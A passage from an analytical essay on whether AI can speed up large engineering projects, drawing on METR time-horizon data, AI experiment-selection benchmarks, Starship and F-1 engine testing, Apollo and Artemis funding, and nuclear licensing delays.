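Suppose a part needs ten rounds of development, each with two weeks of design, six of manufacture and two of testing, for a total of 100 weeks. AI that did the design instantly would cut the total to 80 weeks. If AI instead predicted test results well enough to halve the number of rounds, the total would fall to 50 weeks, even if each design still took two weeks.

### Software

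If AI can speed up any kind of engineering, it should speed up software engineering, where manufacturing costs almost nothing and a test can take seconds. An AI agent can write a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again hundreds of times a day.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of this form:

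chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model may finish much sooner.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

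The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

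It is also unclear how much these tasks resemble ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. Software scores every task, so none can depend much on judgement. No task involves working with other agents, and very few penalise a single mistake. METR has since added tasks that call for more judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

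OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated share of OpenAI researchers' tasks that agents complete alone rose.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months but is still only about a twelfth of 27 hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although this extrapolates well beyond the data. Naam also finds, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the well-known forecasts predict. An engineer can use an agent that fails half the time as long as failures are easy to spot. In OpenAI's work, success rates ranged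 from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Gains in individual productivity also overstate how much faster a whole project moves. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

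Kwa, who led the original work on time horizons, explains how such a gap can arise. If researchers spend half their time coding, instant coding would at most double their pace, by Amdahl's law. They could write far more than twice as much code, but much of it would be used to test extra ideas that are no better than the old ones. Even so, doubling the pace of a large engineering effort would be a big change, and premise 4 gives no reason to expect it.

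### Choosing experiments

AI could save more time by reducing the number of tests than by designing faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this for research on AI itself. For each of eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent ran all the experiments, so coding skill made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

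The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

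All the problems had a quick, reliable score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested an earlier model, Opus 5.0, without showing it the score, telling it only that one existed. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's with the score to 0.54 times without it. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts always had the score, so the comparison favors them. But many engineers have to invent their own measure of success, as Rocketdyne did when it started putting bombs in its engines.

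Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' solutions by novelty and found none with a component that was missing from the literature, and the experts' solutions had none either. Most engineering also uses known components, so the lack of invention is a weaker objection here than it would be in science. The models' handling of random variation is a more practical weakness. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

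Engineers can skip a test if they can predict its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the slow trend continues, the best models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

### Proofs about programs

Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined range, whereas testing shows only that it works on the inputs someone tried. The standard example of how much work verification takes is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines of verified code per person per day.

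In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. An earlier version needed much more help. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, describes that version completing many complex steps alone but needing a person as its "project manager".

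Many of Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries cover much less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does everything its specification requires. One, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification on a different task, translating proofs between two languages, but this is the company's own figure.

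Even so, validation by proof takes far less work with AI. People still have to state the right property to prove, as they do in mathematics. Flight software that meets its specification could still crash the spacecraft if the specification has the wrong units.

### Chips and circuit boards

A chip is a physical product, but its designers describe it in code and can simulate almost all of it before they make it. In May 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites and scores programs, had removed unnecessary bits from the code for a circuit that multiplies tables of numbers, and that engineers had added the change to an upcoming version of Google's AI chip. This is a real but small contribution to hardware. Google also reported in its paper that standard design tools, which run later in the process, had found the same saving.

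AlphaEvolve did more for the software that runs on the chips. It made one important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The overall gain was smaller because the routine took up only a small part of the training time, an effect known as Amdahl's law.

Chip design could gain a lot from better checking. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of projects got a chip fit for production from their first manufacturing run, and each further run can take months. The most common cause in these surveys is a mistake in the logic. Designers already prove small parts of a chip correct, but rely on huge numbers of random tests for the whole chip. AI agents could find many logic mistakes before manufacturing, which would reduce the number of runs.

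Circuit boards are simpler, and an AI layout has been tested in finished hardware. In December 2025 the American company Quilter announced that its AI had laid out a small working computer with 843 components on two boards. The computer started up on the first attempt. Quilter says the project took 38.5 hours of human work and estimates that it would have taken 428 hours, 11 times as long, without its software. The electronic design followed an existing one, and the AI decided where to put the parts and the wires between them.

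### Engines, simulations and mechanical design

Software has also designed rocket engines that people have built and fired. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a 5-kilonewton copper engine that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, like the F-1. The company's software, Noyron, designed the engine, and another company 3D-printed it. LEAP 71 says that going from the final specification to manufacture took less than two weeks and that the engine worked the first time. That December the company fired an aerospike, an engine with an inside-out nozzle that is hard to cool.

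Noyron designs engines by applying rules of physics, geometry and manufacture that LEAP 71's engineers wrote to a given specification. News reports called these engines "AI-designed", but Noyron is not a language model and did not learn from data. Its results support the claim that much of engine design is reasoning that a computer can do. But the engine was about 1,300 times less powerful than the F-1, and small engines largely avoid the F-1's worst problem because pressure waves cross a small chamber much faster, which gives the burning fuel less time to respond.

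Engineers could also test more designs on a computer by training a neural network on the results of slow simulations and using it in their place. For DrivAerNet++, a public dataset of car shapes, researchers at MIT simulated the air flow around 8,000 designs, which took about 3 million processor-hours, or about 375 per car. A network trained on the results can estimate the drag of a new shape in seconds. But because it learned from simulations rather than wind-tunnel tests, it also reproduces the simulations' errors.

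The best-tested networks of this kind forecast the weather. The European forecasting centre began using one regularly in February 2025, and reports that it is more accurate than the centre's physics-based model on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The network learned from decades of recorded weather, and forecasters can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Few engineers have that much data or can check their predictions that quickly.

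Claims from other fields deserve more suspicion. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that reported a machine-learning method outperforming a standard one at solving equations related to fluid flow. In 60 of them (79%), the standard method was a weak choice or the comparison was unfair.

Fewer tests measure whether language models can design machines. Toby Simonds' *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) describes a benchmark in which language models designed small rockets to reach a target height or land at a chosen spot, and a flight simulator scored each design. The leading models of early 2025 had plenty of engineering knowledge, but they improved little in response to the simulator's results and ended up scoring below a human expert. Simonds then trained a much smaller model by trial and error in the simulator, and it outscored both the leading models and the expert. The small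 model improved because it could practise against an automatic score, as models do in software. Nobody built the rockets, so the benchmark did not test whether the designs would fly outside the simulator.

### Robots on production lines

Robots could speed up manufacturing. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots. The company reports that in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot handling one part a minute would fail, and need someone to step in, about every 25 minutes.

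Other robots have worked for longer. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Again, the company supplied the numbers, and the robots repeated the same movement.

An Apollo-scale project makes a few copies of something new, unlike a car factory, which makes the same thing thousands of times. On the Saturn V's second stage, robots would have had only a few chances to learn each difficult weld. Printing metal parts may help more in such projects, because it lets engineers change a part without making new tools.

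### How SpaceX developed Starship

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, needed a great many hardware tests, which suggests that simulation has not yet replaced most of them. In October 2025 SpaceX reported that it had built more than 600 Raptor engines for Starship and run the engine's second version for more than 226,000 seconds, as long as about 1,370 full-length burns of an F-1.

| | Saturn V | Starship, to October 2025 |
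|---|---|---|
| Full flights | 13 | 11 |
| First-stage engines | 5 | 33 |
| Flights that lost the upper stage before its planned end | 0 | 6 |
| People on board | 10 flights | None |

Starship's losses don't show that SpaceX's engineers are worse at prediction than NASA's were. SpaceX chose to accept more failures. It builds ships quickly, flies them without crews and uses the results to change later ships. NASA did more of its testing on the ground, partly because it planned to put astronauts on the third Saturn V. SpaceX is also attempting more, since it wants to recover and reuse both of Starship's stages.

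But the causes of the losses do show the limits of simulation and ground tests. After the seventh flight, in January 2025, SpaceX concluded that vibration in the ship, probably several times stronger than in testing, had strained the propulsion system and led to a propellant leak and a fire. SpaceX made changes, but the eighth ship failed at almost the same point in its flight because of a different problem, an engine fault. The ninth ship was lost after a part in the fuel tank's pressure system failed.

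The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, is an earlier example of the risk of skipping full ground tests. Its first stage had 30 engines, but the Soviet Union never built a stand to fire the whole stage on the ground. All four N1s failed in flight between 1969 and 1972 while the first stage was still burning. The Saturn V's builders, by contrast, tested complete stages before flight.

Blue Origin's BE-4 engine took about as long to develop as the F-1, though its designers had far better computers. The company began work in 2011, first fired a complete engine in 2017, and first flew the BE-4 in January 2024. Money and management probably account for some of those 13 years, but computer simulation had not made large engines quick to develop.

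### The F-1 programme run today

Project First used about 2,000 full-scale firings in four years, or about ten a week. A simulation could replace most of them only if it showed which injectors let a pressure wave grow.

A direct calculation would be enormous. The F-1's chamber held roughly a cubic metre, and the drops of fuel were a fraction of a millimetre across. Dividing the chamber into cells a tenth of a millimetre wide gives a trillion cells. Sound crosses a cell in about a ten-millionth of a second, so following a wave for 45 milliseconds takes about 450,000 steps. If each graphics processor updated 100 million cells a second, which is optimistic for burning gas, 10,000 processors would need about five days, and Rocketdyne would have fired about seven real engines in that time.

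Computers can handle a problem of this size. In 2025, a team led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology used more than 200 trillion grid cells to simulate the exhaust from a 33-engine rocket. But the simulation left out the burning of fuel drops inside the engines, which was where the F-1's trouble started.

In practice, engineers use larger cells and approximate the small details with formulas based on experiments. In 2016 Annafederica Urbano and colleagues simulated a German research engine with 42 injectors under two operating conditions. The simulation correctly distinguished the stable condition from the unstable one and got the main frequencies about right, although the wave grew only after the researchers added a large disturbance. But two conditions are a small sample, and the F-1 released heat roughly 300 times as fast. Its fuel also entered as a liquid, while the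 research engine's hydrogen was already a gas.

Even today's simulations probably could not have replaced most of the F-1's test firings on their own, but they might have ruled out poor designs before anyone built them. Rocketdyne had 14 hole patterns and 15 baffle layouts, which made 210 possible combinations, and a model that was right more often than not would have helped the company choose among them.

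AI could also use the results of earlier firings to choose the next one. Published evidence from other kinds of experiment gives a rough idea of how many fewer firings would be needed. If Opus 5.5's factor of 2.3 applied to injectors, 2,000 firings would become about 870. The median factor in Keith Brown's comparison of automated laboratories was six, which would leave about 330. At ten firings a week, the programme would take between 8 and 20 months instead of four years. Neither factor comes from rocket engines, where each test is noisier and can destroy the equipment, so the true reduction could easily be smaller.

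Engineers would still need some test firings, whatever the computer predicted. To be 95% confident that fewer than one disturbance in 100 fails to die out, they need to see 299 disturbances in a row die out. They need fewer if they measure how quickly each one fades and find a wide margin, and they can create several disturbances in one firing by setting off several bombs. But a prediction cannot provide this confidence for an engine far outside the range of past tests.

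The injector was also only one part of an engine that took eleven years to develop. Saving 2.3 to 3.4 of those years would have made the engine's development 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast, provided that nothing else, such as the oxygen pump, delayed it instead.

A designer today might avoid the F-1's kind of instability. The Raptor turns both propellants into gas before they reach the main chamber, so there are no fuel drops to evaporate. Starship also uses 33 smaller engines instead of five huge ones. Both choices reduce the risk of instability but bring other difficulties, such as building pumps that survive hot, oxygen-rich gas and making dozens of engines work side by side. AI may be most useful when engineers are choosing a design, because it can quickly compare many options and find one whose behaviour they already know how to predict.

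### Known physics and unwritten knowledge

Drexler and others who expect AI to speed up engineering can point out that engineers get to choose what they work on. They can pick familiar materials, stay within the range of existing measurements and add a margin of safety, whereas a scientist explaining superconductors has to deal with whatever nature does. The remaining engineering work is mostly reasoning over known physics, and AI is getting much better at that. The software, the circuit board and LEAP 71's engine all support this view.

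The opposing view is that the knowledge that matters most is often unwritten. When NASA engineers took apart a stored F-1 engine in 2012 and 2013, they had the original drawings, but found that the builders had adjusted each engine by hand and had never recorded many of their tricks. A language model given every document about the F-1 would have lacked that information too.

Sometimes even the people doing the work don't know why it succeeds. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The new plant followed the old records, but the product was faulty. Investigators eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The government spent $69 million on the production problems. Better reasoning might have led the investigators to suspect the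 ingredients sooner, but they would still have had to make and test new batches.

Both views fit some of the evidence, and which one fits depends largely on how far a design departs from what people have already built. A circuit board copied from a working one can start up on the first try. Starship's engineers had excellent simulations and still needed flights to find out how strongly the ship would vibrate. Apollo-scale projects go far beyond existing practice, so they need hardware tests most.

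Large safety margins can reduce that need, though they add weight or expense. That is often acceptable in a factory or a power station, but a Moon rocket can carry little extra weight because so little of its lift-off mass is payload.

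## Money, organisation and permission

NASA has known how to land people on the Moon since 1969, but nobody has landed there since 1972. This suggests a rival to the argument from Apollo: great leaps depend mainly on someone paying for them, organising them and accepting their risks. Casey Dreier, a space-policy specialist at the Planetary Society, holds a similar view and, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, calls the landings "a triumph of political consensus" as well as of engineering.

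### What Apollo cost

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

| Part | Billions at the time | Billions of 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 8.1 | 99 |
| Launch vehicles | 9.4 | 118 |
| Development and operations | 3.1 | 32 |
| All direct costs | 20.6 | 249 |
| Facilities, salaries and overheads | 5.2 | 60.5 |
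| Total | 25.8 | 309 |

The robotic probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised docking, bring the total to $28 billion. Engine development for the Saturn rockets included some of the hardest technical problems but took only $880 million, about 3% of Apollo's cost, so a programme can depend on a step that takes up little of its budget.

At its peak NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (2012). Apollo's spending rose more than tenfold between fiscal years 1961 and 1964, and by mid-1966, three years before the landing, NASA had committed half of the final total. NASA supposedly had an informal motto, "waste anything but time", and the early money let engineers work on several hard problems at once and keep a second design in reserve.

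Congress paid because of the Cold War, but the choice of goal depended on engineering. Kennedy asked von Braun which feat gave the best chance of beating the Soviet Union: a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing. According to The New Atlantis, von Braun called the chance "sporting" for a trip around the Moon and "excellent" for a landing. NASA could answer quickly because it had been studying a landing since 1959. A less confident answer might have led Kennedy to choose something else, so the decision to pay depended partly on what engineers knew.

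Money and resolve are also not enough when the necessary knowledge is missing. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and researchers then found that cancer is many diseases, most of them very hard to treat. According to MIT Technology Review, technology can solve a big problem only if leaders and the public care about it, institutions support the work, the problem is technological and people understand it. Apollo met all four conditions. The rival explanation, that the bottleneck is money, organisation and permission, therefore works best for technologies where the knowledge already exists, such as those for a return to the Moon.

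### Artemis

Artemis is NASA's programme to land people on the Moon again. It began with a presidential directive in December 2017, and in 2019 the White House set 2024 as the target for the landing. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) covers the money and staff of both programmes, and *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) gives the odds of losing a crew.

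| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | May 1961 | December 2017 |
| First landing | July 1969 | Planned for 2028 |
| Spending to first landing, 2025 dollars | About $290 billion | About $105 billion, projected |
| NASA's own staff | 10,000 in 1960, nearly 35,000 in 1964 | About 14,000 in 2026 |
| Risk of losing the crew on a landing mission | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |

The $290 billion appears to include Gemini and the robotic probes. Apollo's annual funding rose to about $42 billion in today's money. Artemis's annual funding stayed roughly flat for most of its life, regardless of the problems its engineers faced.

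An uncrewed Artemis spacecraft flew around the Moon in November 2022, and four astronauts followed in April 2026. In February 2026 NASA added a test flight before the Moon landing. NASA (2026) now plans to send a crew into Earth orbit in 2027 to dock with test versions of the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers. The landing would follow in 2028 with whichever lander is ready.

By December 2026 neither lander had flown. SpaceX's is a version of Starship that has to refuel from other ships in Earth orbit. Nobody has transferred very cold propellant on that scale, and SpaceX expects to try it for the first time in early 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*. Blue Origin lost a rocket and damaged its launch site in a ground test in May 2026. Világgazdaság's *Történelmi évet zárt az űripar* (2026) gives January 2027 as the earliest date for the company's next launch.

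Artemis shows that established physics and six earlier Moon landings are not enough to produce a quick landing. It also fits the view that money matters, since Artemis has about a third of Apollo's funding and will take 10 to 11 years instead of eight, even without further delays.

But Apollo and Artemis differ in much more than money, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of funding. SpaceX's lander is 52 metres tall, about seven times the height of Apollo's, and has to land near the south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees. NASA requires the landers to tolerate slopes of only 8 degrees. Engineers who took apart a stored F-1 engine found that some of the old skill had been lost. About one in five NASA employees left in 2025. The cost comparison is also uneven, because the $105 billion excludes what NASA spent on the rocket and capsule before 2017 and what SpaceX and Blue Origin have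 invested.

More money may not have brought the Moon landing forward in proportion. The New Atlantis argues that Apollo left behind a network of centres and contractors that Congress has kept paying mainly to preserve jobs, and that NASA could have assembled Moon missions in orbit using smaller rockets. On that view, the problem is how the government spends. NASA's own staff recently redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months for about a tenth of an outside supplier's quote, which is a small piece of evidence for this view.

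Attitudes to danger have changed too. Apollo made seven attempts to land. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the crew, the chance of losing at least one crew was about 52%. At 1 in 30, it would have been about 21%. To be 95% confident from test flights alone that the risk is no higher than 1 in 30, NASA would need 89 landings in a row without a fatal failure, but it requires only one uncrewed landing from each company. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysis and tests of parts, which take time that Kennedy's NASA did not always spend.

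### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest the US government has come to an Apollo for AI-driven science. In his order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Kratsios, the White House science adviser, called it the largest mobilisation of the government's scientific apparatus since Apollo, but the order committed no money (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

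About 15 federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to AI models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee has proposed capping Genesis work at about $468 million instead. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop, "We are limited by funding."

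Together the pledges come to about 2.4% of Apollo's cost, though the comparison is a little unfair because Apollo also started small. In the first full fiscal year after Kennedy's speech, NASA committed $881 million to Apollo, or somewhat over $10 billion in today's money. Two years later the annual figure was 3.6 times as large, and no such increase is in sight for Genesis.

Genesis is also a different kind of programme from Apollo. Kennedy set one goal with a deadline, and anyone could see whether NASA had met it. Genesis had 297 projects by October 2026. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes another, which will build a detailed simulation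 of the SPARC fusion machine. Some aims have dates. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Gil wants quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. But the main aim is to double the productivity of American research, and economists do not agree on how to measure that productivity.

After a year, the visible results are mostly infrastructure. The department has built a platform that gives researchers AI models, simulation tools and laboratory data through a single login, and has prepared hundreds of datasets for AI to use. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some of the audience were disappointed in July when the long-awaited demonstration turned out to be a recorded video. None of this is evidence of failure. A year after Kennedy's speech, NASA had still not decided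 whether the Moon landing would involve docking two craft in lunar orbit.

### Data centres

Private companies are spending far more on AI than Genesis is. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres and their equipment, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. Each figure exceeds the cost of the whole Apollo programme in today's money. The 2025 total equals about 1.3% of American economic output, compared with about 0.4% for Apollo in 1966, although some of the companies' building was abroad.

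Nobody had to persuade Congress, because the companies expect to make a profit. The rival explanation, that leaps need political consensus, therefore applies only to leaps that no customer will pay for, such as the Moon landing.

The construction of AI data centres is an Apollo-scale effort in money and speed. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set up its first Memphis data centre, with 100,000 AI chips, in 122 days in 2024. The company powered the site partly with gas turbines and ran them for about a year before the county granted an air-quality permit for 15 of them. xAI argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit, which local campaigners disputed.

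A data centre is not an Apollo-scale leap, because its builders install ever more of the chips, electrical transformers and cooling systems that suppliers already make. Cooling the newest racks with liquid takes real engineering, but it stays close to existing practice. The AI models that run there have a better claim to being such a leap, because they can do things no machine could do ten years ago, though they still fail too often at long tasks to meet a strict standard of reliability.

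SpaceX's plan to put data centres in orbit would depart further from existing practice. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission allowed the company to launch up to a million data-processing satellites. This permission came well before the engineering was ready. According to Világgazdaság, SpaceX has yet to work out how to cool and replace the satellites, and has more than a decade to launch them.

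### A reactor licence

Developers of nuclear reactors usually have to wait for permission. The American company NuScale applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor. The application ran to about 12,000 pages, and NuScale says preparing it took two million hours of work and more than $500 million.

The NRC's experts finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, after 44 months. The design then had to become a federal regulation, which required a public comment period and a vote by the commissioners. That took another 29 months, until January 2023. Even if AI had prepared the application and done the technical review instantly, the legal steps would still have taken more than two years.

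Those steps could be changed. NuScale later applied for approval of a more powerful version of its reactor through a procedure that does not require a new regulation, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, about 22 months after accepting the application. That same month, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

Some delays have a physical cause. Using a new reactor fuel requires evidence of how it behaves after years of radiation. American researchers put the first samples of one modern coated fuel into an Idaho test reactor in December 2006, took them out in November 2009 and then heated them to see whether they would leak. They finished irradiating the last set in 2020. A Genesis project at Los Alamos aims to direct fuel qualification with AI, which might reduce the number of samples needed. AI cannot make radiation damage build up faster. A test reactor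 with a stronger neutron beam can speed it up somewhat, at the risk of causing different damage.

A licence also doesn't guarantee that a reactor will be built. NuScale's first customers, a group of towns in the western United States, cancelled their plant in November 2023. Its expected electricity price had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few towns had signed up. The plant was expected to cost $9.3 billion to build, so even if AI had saved the whole $500 million spent on the licence application, that would have been about 5% of the cost of one plant.

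Liability adds a less visible delay, because companies that may have to pay for accidents test for longer or do not build at all. In 1957 Congress limited what the nuclear industry would owe after an accident, because private companies and their insurers would not accept an unlimited risk. Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. The engineering of light aircraft hardly changed over the next few years, but Cessna started making them again after a 1994 law barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old.

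### What AI could loosen

AI could shorten the time spent reading, writing and calculating, but people would still decide how much evidence to require, how much money to spend and how much danger to accept.

| Source of delay | What AI could do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents and their review | Draft them and find errors much faster | Whether regulators trust an AI's analysis |
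| Hearings, comment periods and votes | Summarise comments, but little else | How long each step lasts |
| Slow physical tests | Choose fewer and more informative ones | How much evidence is enough |
| Danger to crews, patients or neighbours | Estimate it better | How much to accept |
| Budgets | Cut design costs and show earlier what is feasible | Whether the goal is worth the price |

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much the right-hand column can matter. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The United States authorised it that December. A faster designer could have saved at most two days. Governments saved years by paying for factories before the trials had finished, running steps side by side and protecting manufacturers from most lawsuits. The vaccine still went through a large trial, which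 enrolled about 30,000 people. The trial finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that a difference in infections between the vaccine and placebo groups soon appeared. Like Apollo, the project built on years of earlier work, in this case on the vaccine's molecules.

AI might make a programme like Apollo easier to fund by lowering its cost. Nobody knows what share of Apollo's money went on work that AI could now do. If it was half, and AI did that work for free, the programme would still cost about $155 billion in today's money, roughly six times NASA's current annual budget. AI might help more by improving feasibility studies. Kennedy relied on von Braun's judgement, but leaders considering a Mars landing or a fusion plant could get a detailed design and a list of the unsolved problems before committing much money.

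Applicants who use AI to work faster could also overload regulators, much as too many papers overload journal referees. The NRC could use AI in its own reviews, but its experts would need a way to catch mistakes made by both the applicant's AI and their own. They could do this with independent calculations and physical tests, which require staff and money that Congress has to provide.

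## What forecasters expect, and which assumptions divide them

Some forecasters expect AI to produce a century of medical progress within a decade, while others expect its effects to spread over several decades, as electricity's did. They disagree mainly about whether AI that can do a researcher's thinking would still need thousands of experiments or only a few, whether robots could build the equipment, and whether regulators, hospitals and companies would take months or decades to act on the results.

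### How well reasoning replaces experiments

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that biology will advance as much in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives as it otherwise would in 50 to 100. He defines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run a project for weeks and direct laboratory robots.

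Amodei bases the forecast on a guess that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as a better microscope, drives more than half of progress in biology. He also guesses that having many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets, and some come surprisingly late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

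These examples benefit from hindsight, because nobody counts the odd observations that clever people tried and failed to turn into tools. Turning a discovery into a treatment can also take years. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen pieces of DNA, but regulators didn't approve a medicine based on it until late 2023. A delay that long would take up the whole decade in Amodei's forecast, so the forecast depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

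Amodei doesn't think intelligence can do everything, and lists five limits on it:

- Cells, animals and hardware work at their own speed.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many shortcuts.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

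Amodei expects AI to get around some of these limits in time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. But a certain number of experiments would still have to be done one after another, which is why he doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year. He therefore accepts much of the argument from Apollo, and differs from DeBardeleben and Blekhman mostly over how much AI can reduce the number of experiments.

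Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition of powerful AI. He has since called for limits on the speed of AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes a new essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", on what AI legislation should include. Limits on speed would delay the start of the 5 to 10 years but not lengthen them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on AI research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

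Their main evidence is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of 0.9 is 0.72). Several ways of extending this and similar trends give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but they are all based on the same short period at a few companies.

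METR's estimate is also uncertain. In *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It reports that under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

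AI research can move this fast because its experiments run on computers, so a forecast about AI research needs further assumptions before it applies to engines or medicines.

### How soon robots can build and test

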